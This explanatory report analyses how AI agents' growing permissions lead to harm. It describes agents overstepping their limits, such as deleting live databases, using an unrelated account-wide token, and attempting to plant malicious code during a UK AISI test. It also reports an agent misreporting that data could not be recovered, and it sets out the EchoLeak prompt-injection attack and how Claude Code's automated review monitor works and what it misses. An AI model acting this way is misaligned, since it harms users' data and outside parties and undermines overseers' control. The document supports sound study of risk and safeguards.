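*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could send an email containing planted instructions, and that Copilot would later read it and leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its removal of suspicious links.

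Copilot needed to read mail and company documents to be useful, and it had defences against sending data out. But its permission to load images automatically let stolen data out, because a Microsoft service would fetch an address that contained the data. Microsoft had restricted loading to approved addresses, but one of those addresses could relay the data elsewhere. A forecaster who listed only Copilot's permissions to read mail, read files and answer questions would have missed image loading, and would have concluded that Copilot was one permission short of being dangerous when it already had all the permissions the attack required.

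Aim Labs reported the problem privately, Microsoft fixed it before the details became public, and nobody found evidence that attackers had used it. EchoLeak is therefore a hazard rather than a realised harm. It supports the claim that such a combination can be exploited, but does not show how often this will happen.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application for his company, SaaStr, with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The warnings may have made the agent less likely to act, but they did not remove any of its permissions.

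According to SaaStr, the application used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The agent needed to write to a database to do its work, but not to one holding real customers' data, so write access to live data was the permission that turned the flaw into harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development and live databases. Under Replit's current design, the agent reads live data through a copy that it can't change.

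The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it. Many accounts of the incident repeat the claim about panic, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is more text from the same model, and this agent had just been wrong about the backups. The agent's permissions are therefore better evidence for a forecaster than its explanation.

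A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane, the founder, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test area separate from the live system. When it encountered a credential problem, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything.

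Crane blamed Railway, the hosting company, for offering no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but that Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. So Crane was wrong that every token had full access, but he seems to have been right that he got no warning. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, so the account-wide token was the permission the agent could most easily have done without. If Crane had listed the agent's permissions, he would have left out this token, because he had created it for another purpose.

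The two accounts also differ on the damage. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered all the data. The deletion had made the backups appear to be gone. Anyone estimating s from Crane's post alone would therefore have overestimated the permanent loss. The recovery still came too late for the rental companies whose customers had arrived on Saturday to collect cars.

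People who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same command directly to Railway's systems did not. The agent sent its command directly. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48 hours to direct commands. The agent's permission to delete is as broad as before, but a mistake of this kind should now do much less harm. A forecaster should grade reversibility for the route the agent will take, which may differ from the one a person would use.

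### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud business, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) summarises reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customers asked about the interruption.

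Amazon and its employees give compatible accounts of Kiro's permissions. Employees told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Kiro inherited these, and the engineer didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as having bypassed a two-person check, but on the Financial Times' account no such check applied in this case. Amazon has since tightened access to live systems by making peer review mandatory.

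Gizmodo acknowledges that a person could have made the same mistake but notes that an agent made this one. The harmful set of permissions is the same for a person and for an agent with that person's role, but the agent takes more actions and may be less likely to hesitate before a destructive one. The firm that granted the role probably judged it safe based on how people behave.

A forecaster can't learn much about h from two other disputes about AI at Amazon without knowing what access the tools had. The Financial Times reported a second AI-related outage, but Amazon says it never affected the company's cloud business. Fortune (2026) covers a later series of incidents. According to CNBC, an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in those incidents and then dropped the reference. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

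### Live internet access in a UK AISI test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It tested seven models with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The developer in charge refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

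Live internet access let the behaviour affect real targets. In a closed network, it would have affected only simulated ones. Switching off the filters also mattered, but probably because it made the behaviour more likely, which belongs in p. According to iTnews, UK AISI said that the test conditions don't reflect commercial use of Mythos 5. It plans finer network controls for later tests, which is sensible because some cyber tests need some network access, but few need unrestricted access.

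UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, but Anthropic found four incidents in other cybersecurity tests in which an outside partner's misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no connection. A permission list copied from the instructions or design documents would have been wrong in all four cases, so whoever makes the list should try each connection that is supposed to be closed.

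### Where the combination rules fall short

In three of these five cases, the agents (at SaaStr, PocketOS and Amazon) were doing ordinary work with no attacker or planted text involved, so the lethal trifecta doesn't describe what went wrong. The Rule of Two would have offered little protection either. Meta's examples of designs that satisfy the rule include a coding agent that can change live company systems, provided it reads only trusted material. Replit's agent was close to this. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, but a reader who remembers only "no more than two" could easily approve such an agent.

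When there is no adversary, the smallest harmful set of permissions often contains only the ability to change something valuable. Whether granting that ability is tolerable depends on delays, backups and approvals. The forecaster should therefore begin step 3 with the actions that nobody can undo, before looking for combinations that an attacker could use. In the office assistant's table, the forecaster would start with deleting contracts and paying invoices, which can both go wrong without an attacker's email.

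Several agents can also hold a harmful combination of permissions that none of them holds alone. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and adds notes to a shared database. A second reads the database and the contracts folder, and writes weekly summaries. A third posts the summaries on a website that suppliers can see. None has all three parts of the trifecta, but the first agent could copy an instruction planted in an email into its notes. That instruction could lead the second agent to include contract terms in its summary, which the attacker could read once the third agent posts it. Each agent might pass a review on its own, especially if a different team owns each one.

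It is safest to assume that two agents share their permissions whenever one can write something that the other reads. An exception is reasonable if only a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list passes between them, since none of these can carry an instruction. The same reasoning applies to a single agent with a memory. The Rule of Two applies to one session at a time, so an agent could save a planted instruction in one session and obey it in a later session that satisfies the rule.

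Splitting a set of permissions among several agents usually lowers h. If the instruction has a 50% chance of getting through each of the three agents, it gets through all three one time in eight. But the firm is less likely to find a split set before an attacker does, because no single team's permission list contains the whole set.

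## Measuring how fast permissions are growing

After identifying the permission that would let a flaw cause harm, a forecaster needs to estimate when the agent will get it. Nobody publishes a count of the permissions agents hold, so the forecaster has to infer their growth from the tools developers install, the actions users let agents take without asking, and the settings vendors switch on by default. These change at very different speeds. The mix of installed tools shifts over months, while one vendor changed its default with a week's notice.

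### The tools that developers install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the largest data set, a count of the tools that developers had published for agents through MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein, a researcher at UK AISI, searched GitHub for projects that mentioned an MCP server and had been bookmarked by at least one user, then added servers from a registry called Smithery. He used a language model to discard entries that weren't real servers, and dropped those without clearly described tools. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024, when MCP was released, and February 2026.

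The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 81% of the time. To estimate usage, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python software.

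| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

A general-purpose tool works in an open-ended setting, such as by controlling a web browser or running any code the agent writes, while a narrow one might only create events in one calendar. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of those published, so their share of downloads grew because people installed them more often. Of these downloads, 94% were of servers that could take actions. A permission list may show a browser as one entry, but an agent with a browser can do whatever the logged-in user can do on any website, including paying for things. The general-purpose label is less reliable than the label for action tools, because the human checkers agreed with the model only 72% of the time.

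The number of payment tools grew about as fast as the number of public tools overall. Stein found 47 servers that could handle payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold rise, while public tools of every kind rose 36-fold. Many of the new payment tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to undo. Tools for business, finance and customer service still made up only 5% of server downloads, against 90% for software and IT. The payment figures are therefore evidence that it has become easy to let an agent pay for things, but not that many people have done so.

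Public tools can give early warning of what chatbots will later offer ordinary users. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. One example chosen in hindsight can't establish a typical delay, but it suggests that watching what hobbyists publish may give forecasters several months' notice.

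Download counts have serious limits as a measure of permissions. They record installations, so a tool that someone tries once counts as much as one that an agent uses all year. They exclude servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that chatbot users switch on. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for writing, 90% of its counted uses are classed as action, even if agents only use it to read.

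A few popular servers dominate the download totals. On npm, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, so one successful browser tool could move the action share by several points. The starting figure of 27% is even less reliable, because it comes from the protocol's first month, when there was little to download. Stein also classified the older servers by the tools they had on 1 October 2025. If developers had added action tools to those servers in the meantime, the true starting share was lower and the rise steeper.

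Newer figures cover actual use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, so the number doubled roughly every month. The hosting company Railway reported that its daily MCP users grew more than 500% between July and August. The foundation promotes the protocol and sells tickets to a conference about it. It also gives no absolute number for ChatGPT, so the total could still be small if the January count was very low. These figures also tell us more about exposure, the N in the risk formula, than about permissions, because an agent that makes 100 times as many calls to the same calendar has no more authority than before.

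### What users let agents do without asking

An agent doesn't have permission to use an installed tool if it must ask before each use. The best evidence on how often agents have to ask is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on records from Claude Code and from customers who build products on the company's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

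Anthropic attributes the rise to trust that builds with experience, which is plausible, but selection may explain part of it. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let agents act without approval. A forecaster at a firm whose staff are new to agents should expect approval to loosen as they gain experience, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

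The average across all users can also fall without anyone becoming more cautious. If half of all sessions come from newcomers at 20% and half from veterans at 40%, the average is 30%. If new customers then raise the newcomers' share to three quarters, the average falls to 25%.

Something similar may have happened to how long Claude Code works before it stops. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users and a return from holiday projects to office work may have changed the mix of tasks. Extrapolating the earlier growth would have given 90-minute turns by April. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the growth came from a small minority of uses. Turn length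 measures autonomy rather than permissions, but longer turns let an agent do more before anyone looks.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, they were still supervising, but in a way that works better against slow failures than fast ones. Someone who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but probably could not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

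In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made both judgements from the text around each call. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

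The 0.8% is less reassuring for an agent that makes many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 200 calls per task would take an average of 1.6 irreversible actions each time. But they aren't spread evenly. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of small edits that are easy to undo, whereas an agent that answers customers' emails may take an irreversible action in most of its runs. The forecaster should therefore count irreversible actions in the firm's own logs, and treat the 0.8% as a description of one company's traffic in early 2026.

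As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had saved a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic's data on user settings. The shell is the text interface through which a user or an agent can run almost any program on a computer. Five per cent of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. So almost everyone who had saved a rule let the agent run nearly anything without asking. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

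People sound much stricter when asked about permissions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control. Some people who say this may have granted such access anyway, because a rule that allows any Python program usually lets the agent read every file its user can read. The survey and the settings data cover different people, so they can't show how common this is. But a forecaster who asks staff what their agents may do should also check the settings files.

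### Why approval may restrain little

A request for approval is a safeguard only if the person reads it and refuses when necessary. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests. That could mean that 97% of the requests were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which at least shows that they would refuse when something held their attention.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to introduce blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that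 testers had approved and would have let through only six that testers refused.

The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at stake, and they were paid to get through the session. People protecting their own work would probably refuse more often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more favourable result from an independent study, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. This figure may overstate how often people would block such actions in real work, because there were only 18 requests, in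 plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. In a real session, someone may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one arrives.

People in Yan's experiment weren't more careful when they were asked less often. In one group, a model approved routine actions and passed only ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Users in that group blocked 53.9% of those seven. Because the model left those decisions to the user, this result doesn't measure how well an automated check works when it can refuse an action by itself, as Anthropic's can. Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

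Field evidence also suggests that reviewers grow less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Better agents seem unlikely to explain the rise, because it followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

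Permission requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. It links 80 of them to users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 to requests that didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the file contains. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examines five commercial agents, the usual alternative to constant requests is a check by another AI model that users can't always control.

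These results affect h in the risk formula. The invented firm's h of 0.05 in 2027 assumed that its employees would miss one bad draft in ten. If they missed as many as Anthropic's testers did, h would be 0.43, and at the rate in Yan's experiment it would be 0.20. In 2028, when a filter on outgoing mail replaces the employees, h is 0.25, which is lower than it would have been with reviewers like Anthropic's testers. A draft email is easier to judge than a shell command, so neither rate may fit this firm well. But if its employees approve most drafts unread, much of the danger forecast for 2028 already existed in 2027. The firm can check whether they do by adding a few harmless fakes to the queue of drafts.

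### When a vendor changes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The change took effect a week later. Customers on its Enterprise plan and those who use Claude through other cloud companies kept the old default, but Anthropic planned to switch them the following month. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the next week. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though some got a message inviting them to switch.

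Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. A language model reviews everything else. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

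Whether this widened or narrowed an agent's permissions depends on how the user worked before. Users who had read every request carefully lost the chance to refuse, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them. Users who had bypassed all checks gained one if they accepted the new default. Many users have a broad shell rule, which auto mode suspends because the most powerful commands would otherwise skip the review. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

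In the risk formula, the automated review is best treated as a control that lowers h, and the actions it reviews are best counted as permissions, since no person approves them. Estimates of its miss rate vary. In the tester study, it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. The testing company Apollo Research attacked the review with synthetic cases, and the miss rate was 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 17% figure deserves the most weight for failures without an adversary because those cases came from real work, though nine misses are too few for a precise rate. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

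Anthropic has an interest in these results because agents that stop less often get more work done. The company reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user who clicks through requests, which is a weak standard if the average user hardly reads them. Its evidence from real use is also limited. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people choose different modes for different work, and a comparison of flagged sessions doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

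Other vendors are also expanding their agents' permissions, although they have published less about it. OpenAI offers automatic review in its coding agent, and the Agentic AI Foundation reported in September that OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's MCP support to tools that take actions. A deployer whose staff use several products may therefore face several changes a year, each on the vendor's schedule.

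### Extrapolating the trend

The simplest way to project a share that can't exceed 100% is a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. Its log-odds, the natural logarithm of share ÷ (1 − share), increase by the same amount every month. For Stein's action tools, the log-odds were −0.99 at 27% and 0.62 at 65%. That is a rise of 1.61 in 15 months, or about 0.108 a month. The log-odds at 80% are 1.39, so the curve needs another 0.77:

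**0.77 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 7 months**

On this projection, action tools reached 80% of downloads in September 2026. Stein's published data stop in February, so they can't confirm it.

The projection is a curve drawn through two observations, with no others to test it against. The wait for the share to reach 80% depends most on the end point. If the true share in February was 60%, the wait is between ten and 11 months, and if it was 70%, a little over four. A few popular servers could easily cause an error of that size. The starting point has less effect. Using the 24% given in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, shortens the wait by less than three weeks.

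Other curves fit the same two points equally well.

| Assumption | Months from February 2026 to 80% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6 | August 2026 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100% | 7 | September 2026 |
| Remaining gap to 100% shrinks by a fixed proportion each month | 11 | January 2027 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 85% | 12 | February 2027 |
| Any curve with a ceiling of 75% | Never | Never |

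Agents will always need to read things, so the action share should level off somewhere below 100%, but nobody knows where. Even with every month's figure for general-purpose tools, the estimate is imprecise. Stein fitted a levelling curve to those figures and got a ceiling of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. A ceiling of 50% would mean that growth had already stopped.

A change of default can make a projection irrelevant even if it turns out to be accurate. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code users had a shell rule, and that share was rising by about a percentage point a week. At that rate, it would have reached 80% around January 2027. In August, auto mode stopped applying most of those rules. The share may still reach 80% on schedule, because the rules stay in the settings files, but it no longer indicates what the agents can do.

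A forecaster should therefore estimate gradual growth and sudden changes separately. Suppose that 30% of a firm's agents can act without a person's approval, that this share is rising by ten points a year, and that there is an even chance a vendor's new default will raise it to 90% within the year. The expected share after a year is 65%, but the actual share will be close to either 40% or 90%. If the harm threshold lies between them, the forecast depends on the probability and timing of the vendor's decision, and a smooth curve through 65% would give a date that is wrong in both cases.

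No published record of default changes is long enough to estimate that probability from, so forecasters have to use judgement. Anthropic made two changes within three months, which suggests that a vendor in its position is more likely than not to make another within a year. A firm can remove much of this uncertainty from its own forecast by having administrators fix the approval mode for everyone. The firm then decides when the next jump happens, and the forecaster can ask the person who will make that decision.

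## Reading incident records

Forecasters should check estimates built from test results and permission lists against the harm that agents have already caused. The main public sources on that harm are incident databases, which collect reports, mostly from the press, of AI systems going wrong. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records, according to Wang and colleagues. The AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms and automation, held 2,249.

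Incident records can reveal ways an agent can cause harm that a permission review would miss. In one case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then couldn't restore that person's place. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rarely include an agent's logs or written reasoning, so the causes of an incident are less certain than the events. If the reports are true, the records give a lower bound on the number of incidents.

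Incident records can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the runs that went well. Suppose a database lists 40 deletions by coding agents in a year. That is one deletion per 25 million runs if the agents made a billion runs, or one per 2.5 billion if they made 100 billion. The true number of deletions is also higher than 40, by an unknown amount.

Incident records can show how large a loss can get, but they are a poor guide to the average loss. Suppose agents cause 200 incidents in a year, of which 180 cost $10,000 each and 20 cost $1 million each. If the press covers one in 20 of the small incidents and four in five of the large ones, the databases will list 25 incidents with an average loss of about $644,000. The true average is $109,000. A forecaster who combined the listed average, as s in the risk formula, with a realistic number of events would overestimate the yearly loss almost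 sixfold. The listed total is less distorted, because the 25 incidents account for about 74% of the money lost.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Most incident databases cover every kind of AI harm, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes one limited to agents. It holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the general databases, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 by merging duplicates. Every record needs a source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. The quotation proves that someone made the claim, but not that every detail is right.

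The registry's most useful feature is that it separates realised harm from demonstrations, and also records how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
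| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

These percentages mostly reflect why people publish. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw and reports it to the vendor has usually harmed nobody. In one of the few exceptions, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented. A deleted database, by contrast, becomes news because someone lost it. Since failed attacks are seldom reported, the 84% doesn't measure how likely an attack is to do harm.

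The overall 38% is even less informative, because it depends on how many disclosures and demonstrations happen to be in the collection. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". For example, a generative AI system took the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

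The split between attacks and accidents is more informative. Of the 81 cases of realised harm, 44 came from attacks or attempts seen in the wild and 34 from failures with no adversary. A forecast that covers only prompt injection would leave out much of the publicly known harm. The true proportion of accidents could be lower, because an owner notices a missing database sooner than a quiet theft of data. But many tests include no accidents. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case involved an instruction planted by an attacker.

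The registry is much less help with h and s. None of its records has usable data on which tools the agent could access, and 390 have no information on whether a safeguard held. Kumar and colleagues also left financial losses and reversibility out of their analysis because too few sources covered them. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second checked them all but could see the first's answers, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

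### Why the registry doesn't show an effect of autonomy

Among the same 336 records, realised harm is much more common where the agent had more autonomy. It appears in 8% of records for approval-gated agents, which need a person's confirmation before an important action, and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues deny that their data show that removing approval makes harm about seven times as likely, for reasons that can be seen in their counts.

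| Autonomy in the event | Records | Attacks seen in the wild and no-adversary failures | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The share of records with realised harm closely follows the share that come from real use rather than research. Only two of the 25 records on approval-gated agents describe an attack seen in the wild or a failure with no adversary, and both involved harm. The other 23 are disclosures and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types. The shares were then 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones,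 so most of the difference between levels disappeared.

The recalculation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. If approval works well, people stop most bad actions before they do damage, and those cases never enter the registry. Approval-gated agents would then have few records from real use because approval protects them, and adjusting for the mix of records would remove the effect the forecaster wants to measure. But the same pattern would appear if approval did nothing and researchers preferred to test approval-gated products. To distinguish between these explanations, a forecaster would need the number of runs at each level of autonomy or a comparison of similar agents with and without approval, and the registry has neither. It is better to estimate how many bad requests approvers catch, as in the tester studies, than to take a multiplier from these shares.

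### What changes as autonomy rises

The Carnegie Mellon study by Wang and colleagues compares the forms that failures take at different levels of autonomy. They searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository for incidents involving agents, screened 950 candidates against their sources and kept 695. They labelled 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead. They then sorted the failures into 12 modes, all of which occurred at both levels.

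| Failure mode (seven of the 12) | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Error goes unnoticed until it affects something else | 114 | 38 |
| No time to step in | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop the agent fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can properly repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| Access granted for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| User becomes unhealthily dependent | 49 | 5 |

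Greater autonomy mainly changed who was harmed and whether the harm could be repaired. In the low-autonomy cases, repair usually meant correcting something the system had written, such as a false accusation. Even then the correction could fail to hold, and one made to Microsoft's Copilot lasted only three days. In the high-autonomy cases, repair meant undoing something the agent had done, and sometimes the action had destroyed what was needed to undo it. For example, a coding agent that was meant to clear one project's cache deleted a whole drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. These cases also harmed outsiders, such as the gym member on the waiting list.

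The finding that all 12 modes occur at both levels is weaker than it sounds, partly because the modes are broad. "Going beyond what the user asked" covers both an image tool that lightened a student's skin and an agent that bought eggs when asked to find cheap ones. Wang and colleagues also derived the modes from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and they acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so some of the apparent effect of autonomy may come from differences between older and newer products.

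The researchers draw no conclusions from the size of the counts, for the same reasons that apply to the registry. Still, a lack of time to step in appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. An obvious mechanism is that an agent that acts without waiting leaves people less time to object. A forecaster should therefore keep a path to harm on the list even when an approval step covers it, give it its own estimates of reach and reversibility, and make new estimates if the approval step is removed.

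### What growth in reports means

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

Few of these incidents involve agents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 entries that the database added from February to April 2026. The largest group, with 22 entries, was scams and consumer fraud that used faked media. Only seven entries involved agents or coding tools going wrong in ordinary work, though agents also appear in some of the five entries on cyberattacks and misuse. If the underlying rate were seven a quarter, about 94% of quarters would have between three and 12 such entries, so a rise from seven to 12 would give a forecaster little reason to think the rate had changed.

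The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger monitor, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It works from clusters of news articles supplied by a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Help Net Security reports that the monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had averaged over 300 in recent months. By 10 November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. That day's entries included job cuts at the airline Qantas and a warning that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, so the total is almost useless for forecasting misuse of an agent's permissions.

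The monitor does have a rough denominator, the number of AI-related news events. In a presentation of its data, the OECD team reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of these events. The monitor's home page now reports that the share has gone down. This is good evidence against reading the rising count as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, but it doesn't show that the danger per use is constant. Suppose AI use grows tenfold while AI news and incident reports both triple. The share of news stays the same, but reported incidents per use fall by 70%. The mix of incidents can also change while their overall share stays stable. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others.

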